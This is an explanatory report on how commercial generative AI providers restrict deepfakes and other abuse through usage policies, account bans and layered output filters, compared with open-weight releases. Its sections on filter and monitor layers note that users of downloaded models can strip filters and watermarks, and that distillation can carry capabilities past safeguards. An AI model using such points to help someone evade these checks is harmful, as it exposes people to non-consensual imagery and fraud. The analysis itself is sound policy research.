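# Usage policies and output filters on commercial generative AI, compared with open release of models and research

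## What is the difference between a restricted AI service and an open release?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Some developers offer them as a restricted service. They keep the model on their own computers and let people use it through an app or a website, under a usage policy, which is a binding list of forbidden uses. They also run filters, which are separate programs that check requests and results and can block them. Other developers make an open release, publishing the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. Many companies do both, with different models.

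A developer that publishes a model loses most of its control over how people use it. The effect is clearest with deceptive media, meaning synthetic images, video, audio or documents made to pass as real or to depict a real person without consent. Examples include sexual deepfakes, cloned voices and forged identity papers. A company can refuse to generate such media on its own machines, but it can't stop other people from generating it with a published model on theirs.

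### Weights, training and generation

A modern AI model is a network of small calculating units. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe training as a process in which an algorithm repeatedly feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. For a leading general-purpose system, the main round of training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model without connecting to its maker.

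Many image generators work by diffusion. In training, software adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. For an edit, the model also uses an uploaded photo as a guide.

People can also train a finished model further, or fine-tune it, on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as making better pictures of cows. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Suppose the weights in one layer form a grid W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a million in all. LoRA uses W + BA in place of W, where B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so training has to set only 16,000 new numbers. The base model plus the add-on is called a model variant. Hawkins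 and colleagues found that 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to make a variant for one person's likeness.

### One photo, two paths

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can check a request such as "edit this photo of a person" at several stages. Before the user sends any request, the provider can refuse them an account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes what happens after a request is sent. A language model compares the request with the company's policy and can refuse it before anything reaches the image generator. A second model, the monitor, then examines the text and the uploaded photo and can stop generation (input blocking). If generation goes ahead, the monitor also examines the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes (output blocking). The picture carries a record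 of its origin in its metadata and an invisible watermark, which help other people recognise it as synthetic later. If the provider notices a pattern of abuse, it can still close the account. Users can try to fool these checks, but they can't switch them off, because the provider controls the computers that run them.

A user could instead send the same photo to a downloaded model such as FLUX.2 [dev], an image generator and editor with 32 billion weights. A compressed version can run on a high-end consumer graphics card. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes the developer's precautions. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, then trained the model further to suppress abusive edits, so some resistance is built into the weights. Visitors must log in, share contact details and accept a licence before downloading. The package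 includes filters and a sample watermark, and the licence requires users to run filters or review the output by hand.

Once the model is downloaded, the user can edit a photo without it leaving their computer. The user decides whether to run the filter and whether to keep the code that adds the watermark. Apart from any resistance trained into the model's weights, only the user can block a request. Black Forest Labs says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they filter, and it sends takedown requests to services that misuse its models. Both measures work only on deployers the company can find. Hugging Face's counter showed about 223,000 downloads in one month, and the developer has no way to see what someone does with the model at home.

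Another company republished the same weights, unmodified and under the same licence, so that people could download them without even clicking through the gate, according to Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* page.

Black Forest Labs also sells a hosted version, FLUX.2 [pro]. For this version, the company itself filters the text, uploaded photos and output, attaches signed metadata, and can ban customers who repeatedly break the rules. It forbids unlawful and abusive uses of both versions, but on the hosted one it can enforce that rule while a request is still in progress.

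### The steps between closed and open

Few releases are fully closed or fully open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a scale from one to the other, and Bengio and colleagues give a later version with seven levels. The table combines the two versions, and most of its examples come from them.

| Step | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
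|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished model | At most, read about it | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| App only | Make requests in the developer's own app | Accounts, requests and results | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Send requests from other software and build products on the model | Accounts, requests and results, with a poorer view of the product's final users | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
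| Further training through an interface | Adapt the model without holding its weights | The training examples it accepts, and all later requests | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights on application | Run and alter the model after approval | Who receives a first copy | FLUX.2 [dev], where approval takes a log-in and a click |
| Open weights | Run, alter and repost the model | Licence terms, against people it can identify | DeepSeek R1 |
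| Open weights with code and data | All of that, and also study or repeat the training | Licence terms, if it sets any | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The main difference is whether the model's weights leave the developer's computers. A developer that keeps the weights can refuse a single request, close an account, or fix the model for everyone overnight. Once the weights are released, a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Requiring people to apply for the weights gives the developer only limited control. Solaiman considers this kind of gating technically unreliable, since approved users can share the file, but still useful as a barrier.

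*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse an open release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but copies elsewhere stay in circulation. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest. Some developers therefore widen access gradually and watch for misuse as they go, a practice known as staged release.

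People who can download an open model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, and gives the example of an open-weight model that needs more computing power than many researchers can get. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes money and skill, which limits how many people could misuse them. This is somewhat reassuring for giant language models, but much less so for image models that fit on a gaming computer.

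### What a paper, code, data and weights each allow

A developer can publish four different things, and each lets the reader do something different. People often call all downloadable models "open source", which obscures these differences.

A paper explains the method, so a competent team can learn from it but must still find the data and pay for the training. Training code lets others repeat the process on their own data, while inference code only runs an existing model. Training data lets outsiders see what went into the model. Researchers who searched large public image collections found pornography, non-consensual images and known child abuse material in them. Weights let a person use the model right away without understanding how it was built.

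The release of FLUX.2 [dev] gives people everything they need to generate pictures, but rather little to help scientists understand why the model behaves as it does. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which grades models component by component, found no scientific paper, training code or data, and a licence that is not among the recognised open-source ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes more generally that benefits and risks depend on the exact combination of parts that a developer publishes.

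Weights are not always decisive, though. The face-swapping programs that spread from 2017 were small. Ding and Suresh (2025) note in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that one image dataset used to train them was 28,000 times smaller than the one used for Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in 2022. Published code and a public dataset may be enough to reproduce a tool of that size, but reproducing a large modern generator also takes a great deal of computing power.

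### Consent and the look of the image

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) applies the term to both real and synthetic images, treats it as a form of image-based sexual abuse, and notes that researchers have not agreed on definitions. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, also count threats to make or share such images. They report that activists object to the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly implies consent.

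Ding and Suresh argue that a fake nude harms the person in it even when nobody believes it is real, because the wrong lies in making a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. They looked at nudify services, the apps, sites and bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and found that the results are often visibly false and are sometimes stamped as fake. They also cite a study of public attitudes in which labeling sexual deepfakes as fictional did not make them seem less wrong.

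Realistic fakes can also harm victims by being mistaken for real pictures. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had suffered this abuse and ten who had committed it. Several victims described the strain of having to prove that a picture was not of them. One woman found that a manager had followed a fake subscription page in her name and believed it was her side job. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

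A label or watermark can help against a cloned voice or a political fake, because the damage depends on somebody being fooled, but it does not prevent the main harm of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Solaiman warns that a filter may be unable to tell a consensual image from a non-consensual one, and the two could in fact be identical. A provider that wants to keep NCII out therefore has to rely on cruder rules, such as a ban on all sexual images of real people.

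### The chain from developer to victim

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) trace how an open model reaches the people who misuse it. A developer trains a base model and publishes the weights, which a site such as Hugging Face, Civitai or GitHub hosts for download. Other people download the model, train variants and upload those, and this cycle can repeat many times. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. An app builder can then add a photo-upload interface to a variant and sell the app to customers with no technical skill. The customer supplies a photo of someone who has no account with any of these parties and has not agreed to their terms.

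Someone with moderate skill can skip the app and run a variant of an open model on their own computer, and some people have got closed commercial models to produce abusive images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four traditional steps for making and sharing such images: find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere public. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, combined these steps in one public reply.

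Kamachee and colleagues see developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks. But a consumer app also depends on services unrelated to AI models: cloud computing, a log-in system, payment processing, and the app stores, search engines and advertising that bring it customers. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites by the publication Indicator, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google's log-in button worked on 53. The firms that provide these services can't remove a capability from weights that are already public, but they can withdraw the services an app needs to make money from those weights.

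The same rule against deceptive media may appear in a developer's licence, a hosting site's terms, an app store's guidelines and a payment firm's contract. Who can still enforce it at each of these steps?

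## What do usage policies forbid, and how are they enforced?

A usage policy is part of the contract a user accepts when opening an account with a hosted model or taking up the licence on downloaded weights. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes it from two similar documents. A model card describes a model's intended uses but binds nobody, and a behaviour policy sets out how the model should respond. But developers also draw on their usage policies when they build a model. Klyman quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI explains that it reduced the erotic material in the training data because such content broke its usage policy.

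### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids using the company's services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". It also forbids using another person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Other clauses prohibit deceit, fraud, scams, spam, impersonation, political campaigning and election interference. OpenAI also bans any sexual material involving people under 18 and reports apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

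A user breaks the likeness rule only if the person depicted did not consent and a viewer might think the result is real, so an obvious cartoon of a politician is allowed. The rule on intimate content depends only on consent. A fake nude made without consent breaks that rule even if it has "AI-generated" stamped across it, which fits Ding and Suresh's argument that such images are wrong because the person did not consent.

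The policy does not name forged identity papers, but making them would fall under its clauses on deceit and fraud or its broader ban on illicit activities. It has no general ban on sexual content for adults. Users may not try to bypass the company's safeguards or test them uninvited, and the limit on testing matters a good deal to outside researchers.

### How other providers write the same rules

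Most large providers forbid roughly the same abuses but define them differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* governs the Claude models, and its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* is shorter and dates from 2024. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* apply to its image generator and built-in photo editor.

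| Provider | Intimate images of real people | Likeness and impersonation | Fraud and forgery | Sexual content in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbids them without consent | Forbids using a likeness without consent where it could confuse authenticity | Forbids deceit, fraud and scams | No general ban for adults |
| Anthropic | Forbids making, sharing or threatening to share NCII, and building tools for it | Forbids misleading impersonation, but allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction | Forbids fraud, and names fake IDs, currency and financial records | Forbidden |
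| Google | Forbids content that facilitates NCII | Forbids undisclosed impersonation of anyone, living or dead, "in order to deceive" | Forbids frauds, scams and other deceptive actions | Forbidden |
| Midjourney | Forbids them all, with the strictest action against users of the photo editor | Forbids images of real people that could serve to harass, defame or harm | Forbids attempts to deceive or defraud | Forbidden |

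A reviewer must judge the user's intent to apply Google's impersonation rule, but not to apply Midjourney's, which depends on what somebody could do with the picture. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is large, but users can't know in advance whether they qualify.

Anthropic, Google and Midjourney forbid all sexual content, which spares them from having to judge consent. Klyman points out that such a rule also stops sex workers from making sexual images of themselves, and may leave the market for those images to people who make them without the workers' consent.

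Anthropic's ban on tools for making NCII covers more than a rule about images would. Someone could ask Claude to write the code for a nudify site and then generate the images with an open model elsewhere. The request for code would break Anthropic's rules even though no abusive image passed through its computers.

ElevenLabs sells voice cloning and other audio tools. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), even a failed attempt to break the rules is a violation. The policy also covers people who reach the technology through a reseller, or through software running on their own device under a written agreement. The company tightened its rules after voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice in January 2024. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, GZERO Media reports, and the next month it added a list of "no-go" voices covering candidates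 for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. It had already banned impersonating private individuals without their consent.

Users have to read more than one document to learn all of their obligations. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examines several from OpenAI alone, including its terms of use for Europe, service terms, usage policies and terms for service credits.

### Counting the prohibitions

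Klyman made the first broad count of these rules, which is now mainly a record of the market in April 2024. He started with a public list of AI developers and checked each one's terms of service. If those had no rules on content, he checked the licence on the developer's main model, and then any document that the terms or licence made binding. He found policies from 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main model.

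He then read the policies line by line and listed every distinct forbidden use, 127 in all. For each developer, he marked which uses its policy named. Disinformation or misinformation appeared in 26 policies, and so did harassment. Child sexual abuse material appeared in 21. Only nine developers restricted political content, all of them startups. Anthropic named the most forbidden uses, 69, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six.

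More policies explicitly ban misinformation than child abuse material, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be so, but all 30 policies also forbid unlawful content in general. A developer could easily have thought child abuse material too plainly illegal to need its own line, whereas misinformation is often legal, so a developer who wants to ban it has to name it.

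Closed developers named 20 forbidden uses on average and open developers 24.5, even though open developers have much less power to enforce their policies. Klyman offers three explanations. Many open developers use ready-made licences that come with a long standard list of restrictions. His sample may also be skewed, because the average leaves out the many open developers with no usage policy, while the closed group includes small companies without big legal teams. And a developer that can't enforce its rules against individuals loses little by adding more.

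The difference between the two groups may be due to chance. The number of forbidden uses varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 15.1 and 13.5. With 18 developers in one group and 12 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3, which is larger than the difference.

A longer list of prohibitions does not make a policy stricter. Klyman's method scores policies higher for itemizing their bans, so a developer that bans all deception in one sentence scores lower than one that bans six kinds of it.

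Later comparisons are smaller. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) covers five providers and again finds Anthropic's terms the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. Google's terms cover many subjects but have only a few specific clauses on each, and DeepSeek's are shorter and fairly general. Every provider except xAI, the developer of Grok, explicitly forbids bullying, humiliating or shaming people. The paper still compares only the wording of the terms, so it can't show which companies enforce them.

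### From approving products to watching users

OpenAI has changed both its rules and how it enforces them, and the changelog beneath its policy shows roughly when. In 2021, developers needed approval for each product they wanted to build on the company's models. OpenAI published requirements case by case, along with lists of uses it would almost always approve or refuse. In a February 2021 changelog entry, it clarified that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed.

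OpenAI abandoned this system in the autumn of 2022. On 25 October, it let developers launch without waiting for a decision, as long as they followed the rules. Two weeks later, it stopped asking them to register their applications and announced that it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November.

Prior approval can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, but the reviewer sees only what the developer declares. Monitoring shows how people actually use the model, but the company often discovers harm only after it has started, and it has to look through its customers' requests to do so. Klyman warns that this surveillance can expose private information if a company protects its data poorly.

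In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate rules on products and content, and on 29 October 2025 it adopted one set of rules for all its services. Its changelog gives little detail about substantive changes. Klyman cites press reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but the entry for that month lists only clearer wording and more guidance for particular services.

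OpenAI's latest revision, the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), brings back prior approval in some cases, listing approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses and for companies that pass access to its models on to others.

### What happens when someone breaks the rules

Enforcement usually begins with software. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including attempts to generate intimate images without consent or get round its safety measures. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring, alongside filters that block some outputs immediately.

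Filters can block permitted requests and let forbidden ones through. Anthropic tells users that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation, and Midjourney warns that a prompt that gets through may still be forbidden. A person may therefore have to look at the context, and ElevenLabs tells users that it considers the content's purpose and the surrounding circumstances.

Victims can also start the enforcement process. ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. Google takes complaints from people whose likeness another user has generated or altered with the image and video tools in its Gemini app. Google does not treat such a complaint as a removal request, so a victim who wants the image or video taken down has to file a separate report.

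If a company confirms a violation, it can choose from several penalties. Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them, or close their accounts, and it may do so even when it only suspects a violation. Midjourney uses warnings, time-outs and bans, and it gives no refund to people it bans for abusing the photo editor. Google notifies the user and may restrict repeat offenders. The restriction can cover their whole Google account, which for many people would mean losing their email too.

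OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs let users appeal. Companies report the most serious cases to the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI report child abuse material they detect, and Anthropic also reports situations where a child may be in imminent danger. ElevenLabs may pass information to the police where the law requires it or where it sees a serious risk of offline harm.

To keep banned people from returning under another name, Anthropic forbids them from opening new accounts or using someone else's, and forbids others from giving them access. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI closed the accounts of a fraud operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked it from registering new ones. The group had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams.

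### The Russian and Iranian bans of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had closed two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one apparently run from Russia and the other from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operations "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both groups used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. This let the Russian operators reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in Russia.

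The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It employed local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

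The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 pieces that about a dozen outlets published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

The bans stopped these operators from using ChatGPT through those accounts, and OpenAI shared what it knew with the authorities. OpenAI also learned a good deal about how the operations worked. The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for its superiors, which showed OpenAI what the group was doing and how well it thought the work was going. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group using its models to write propaganda. OpenAI would not have seen the reports if the group had written them with an open model on its own computers.

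OpenAI did its own check of the influence campaigns' impact because operators have reason to exaggerate in reports to a boss. It found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns relying on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

This finding also shows that a ban could undo little. Closing an account does not withdraw a published article or a forged document that people are already sharing. The research centre's staff had written much of its material without AI. OpenAI observed that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. The operators lost a convenient writing tool but kept their staff, false identities and any contacts with editors.

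They could also use another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that OpenAI caught returning after a ban, using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published the following February, describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one AI model.

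That operator's dealings with ChatGPT also show the limits of refusing individual requests. ChatGPT declined to help the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations. Editing a report is an ordinary office task, so a system that judges each request separately may have little reason to refuse it. A reviewer who can see the account's whole history has a better chance of recognizing the misuse.

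### Different access for different users

Providers can also restrict who uses a model, or give different people different versions of it. The simplest restriction is an identity check. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026). The change does not apply to business and developer accounts, which have separate agreements. Identity checks make a ban harder to evade because a banned user can't return just by signing up with a new email address.

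Under a stricter arrangement, a company reserves some abilities for people it has approved. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. It has gone further with its two newest models, which the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes as the same model underneath. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

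This approach suits knowledge with both good and bad uses. A security firm may need to write an attack to test its own defences, so it makes sense to ask who is making the request. The approach helps less with NCII, because a professional qualification doesn't give anyone a legitimate reason to make a fake nude of someone who has not agreed to it.

Governments often get separate terms. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its rules for an approved use, subject to conditions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ElevenLabs requires government bodies to get written approval before using its services.

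Resellers make it harder to enforce policies against individual users. A company that passes requests on to a model may look like a single customer to the provider, even if thousands of people use it. The provider then needs the reseller's cooperation to cut off one abuser, and closing the reseller's account cuts off all its users. OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives outsiders direct access to its models, but not for a company that only builds a feature on them. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that secretly route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. Midjourney largely avoids the problem by offering almost nobody a programming interface and allowing each user only one account.

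Authorised resellers also have trouble with the rules. Klyman noted that Amazon's cloud service carried models from seven developers, each with its own policy. He compared pairs of policies by counting how many of 127 categories of use both prohibited or neither did. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on less than 60 per cent of the categories. Amazon would therefore have needed a different filter for almost every developer, or one set of rules as strict as all seven policies combined. Klyman found little evidence that companies like Amazon had built such tools.

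### Why licences on open weights are hard to enforce

A developer that publishes weights can attach its rules to the licence. Responsible AI Licences are standard texts that let people use, change and share a model as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion came with one. Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama language models and attached a usage policy to it.

The written rules for open-weight models resemble those of a hosted service. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the terms for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion all forbid deceit or misinformation, harm to others and breaches of the law. Violating the Llama 4 policy can end the user's licence. For Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion, the developer may restrict use.

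To enforce such a rule, the developer has to learn that somebody has broken it, which is hard once the model runs on other people's computers. If it finds a violator, it still needs a legal basis for stopping them. The licences rely on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. The developer might instead claim breach of contract, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from an unofficial copy may never have agreed to the licence.

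Licence terms can also be hard to enforce once a model has been passed on. Klyman cites a legal argument that people who receive a model under a Responsible AI Licence have no duty to enforce its terms against those they pass it on to, and that the original developer can't sue those later users. Even a developer that won its case would gain little by ending the licence of an anonymous person who makes abusive images at home, because that person would still have the weights.

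Companies have lawyers, assets and a reputation, and Klyman expects most of them to comply with a model's licence even if nobody checks. Many individuals will comply too, because they don't want to make forbidden content. The licence therefore works best on those least likely to cause the worst harm, although it could still deter a business from building a questionable product on the model.

Meta's licence also requires users to cover the company's losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of Llama. Klyman sees usage policies generally as a way to shift responsibility from the developer to the user, who may be poorly placed to bear it. Some clauses are so broad that Meta is unlikely to want to enforce them fully. The Llama 2 policy banned any use related to operating heavy machinery if it risked injury, and Klyman thinks this could plausibly have covered a robotics company that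 used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands.

Some developers attach no usage rules to their models. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 do not restrict what people use a model for, and a licence that did would not meet the usual definition of open source. Alibaba releases its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and also has a usage policy, but the pages that describe the models do not mention the policy, so someone who downloads Qwen may never learn that it exists.

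### The ban on training rival models

Many providers also forbid customers from using a model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. OpenAI set out its ban in much more detail in November 2026. Nobody may use its models or their outputs to help train a model intended as an alternative to its own. The ban covers writing training examples, scoring another model's answers and choosing which data to keep, even if somebody else does the training. People may still use the models for research, software development and testing other systems.

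OpenAI presents this as a safety rule. It argues that a capable model needs safeguards in proportion to its risks, and that training another model on its outputs can pass on the capabilities without the safeguards. The concern is reasonable. Someone could collect thousands of good answers from a closed model, train an open one on them and publish the weights. Anyone could then use some of the closed model's skill without its account checks or filters.

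The ban also protects OpenAI from competition. Klyman found in 2024 that six of the 30 developers he studied explicitly banned training on their models' outputs. Another 16 forbade using their models to build a competing service, which has much the same effect. He argued that such clauses restrict the supply of training data and concentrate the market. In July 2024, by contrast, Meta began letting people use the outputs of Llama 3.1 to improve other models. Klyman suspects Meta did this to gain market share.

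OpenAI's wording fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. The rule applies to any model that would replace OpenAI's own, even one with excellent safeguards. It doesn't cover a small, unsafe model trained for a purpose OpenAI doesn't serve, although other clauses might. A rule written purely for safety would depend on the new model's safeguards. Anthropic bans training any AI model without its permission, whether or not the model competes with Claude. This is closer to what the safety argument requires, but it also lets Anthropic decide which competitors may learn from its work.

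### What companies disclose about enforcement

Providers publish their rules in full and describe their penalties in general terms, but they have disclosed much less about how often they impose those penalties. Klyman reports that, of 14 developers who answered questions about their transparency in 2024, ten gave some broad details of how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions to the people affected. Social media companies were already publishing regular enforcement reports.

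OpenAI has since published a series of reports on the misuse it has found, and they provide much of the best public evidence about bans. One of them, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covers a group of accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel. It appeared six weeks before the October case. Because these reports describe operations that the company detected and chose to write about, they can't show what share of the abuse it catches or how many innocent users it bans by mistake.

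Enforcement totals would also be hard to interpret. In the 2024 exercise, Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Perhaps hardly anyone had broken the rules, or perhaps Google had not yet begun to look very hard for violations, and outsiders could not tell which.

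## How do output filters work, and how often do they err?

A filter can stop a forbidden picture before anyone sees it, whereas closing an account comes too late for the pictures already made. But a filter has to work within seconds, usually without human review. It lets through some pictures that the policy forbids and blocks some requests that the policy allows, an error called over-refusal. OpenAI's image and video filters are a useful example of how such systems work and how often they fail, because the company publishes test results for them.

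### The layers of an image filter

ChatGPT's filter checks the written request, then any uploaded photo, then the finished picture. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), in April the first check used classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to tell allowed requests from forbidden ones. By September, when OpenAI published its card for version 2.5, a language model that reads the policy had replaced them. The monitor that examines photos and finished pictures also reasons about the policy.

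A model that reads the policy can follow a new rule as soon as someone writes it down, while a classifier needs new examples. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a filter that reads the policy, reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The model's reasoning can also take a lot of time and computing power.

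OpenAI's version 2.5 also checks an uploaded photo and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. A system that checked them separately might accept a photo of a colleague and a request for a picture of someone being arrested, since each is harmless alone, but together they could produce a defamatory fake.

The check on the finished picture is meant to catch forbidden images that come from innocent-looking requests. A user can describe a forbidden scene in roundabout words, or the generator can add something nobody asked for. The check examines the picture itself, without predicting what the words will produce.

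Some of the protection comes from the generator itself. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture where it can. Testers gave both modes prompts written to provoke forbidden images. Before filtering, 22.0 per cent of the pictures generated in standard mode broke the policy, compared with 6.7 per cent in thinking mode.

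Users can't switch off any of these layers, but someone who runs a downloaded model such as Stable Diffusion can remove the filter that came with it.

### Known images and new ones

Providers use an older method to detect child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, describe it as comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images that people have already identified and verified. The software computes each new file's hash and looks for it on a list. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* page says the company's list comes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a charity that builds detection tools. The video company Runway also scans all user uploads against such lists, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

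A match with a listed image is strong evidence because someone has already looked at the original. A newly generated image won't be on any list, so both companies also run classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five such classifiers are on the commercial market, and that Thorn's and Google's account for most of the outside tools that platforms say they use. In November 2026 OpenAI released another, free to organisations it has vetted.

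Hash matching is much less useful against fake nudes of adults. A victim's picture could be added to a list once someone reports it, but by then someone has probably shared it. Stopping the first copy requires a filter that can judge new images.

### What video adds

A video filter has more material to examine. OpenAI introduced Sora 2, which generates video and sound, in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company checked the prompt, then scanned individual frames of the output, a written description of the scene, and a transcript of the sound. If a clip showed a person at a desk making a fraudulent appeal for money, only the transcript would reveal the fraud.

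A transcript records the words but not whose voice speaks them, so checking it can't reveal a cloned voice reading an ordinary sentence. OpenAI dealt with much of this risk by limiting what Sora 2 could do. At launch, users could not turn an uploaded video into a new one or generate public figures from a text prompt. Sora 2 also blocked videos of other real people unless those people had opted in through cameo, a feature that let users control how others used their likeness.

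OpenAI set stricter filters for users it believed to be under 18 and for uploads that seemed to show a minor. It also restricted videos in Sora's public feed more tightly than videos users made privately, so a clip could be allowed privately but blocked from the feed.

### Labels that block nothing

OpenAI attaches a signed record of origin to each picture that passes every check. The record is metadata in the C2PA format, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signature lets software detect later tampering. The record is stored separately from the picture's pixels, so a screenshot does not preserve it.

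A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image itself. For version 2.5, OpenAI adopted SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and adds it to images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Videos downloaded from Sora also carried a visible moving watermark.

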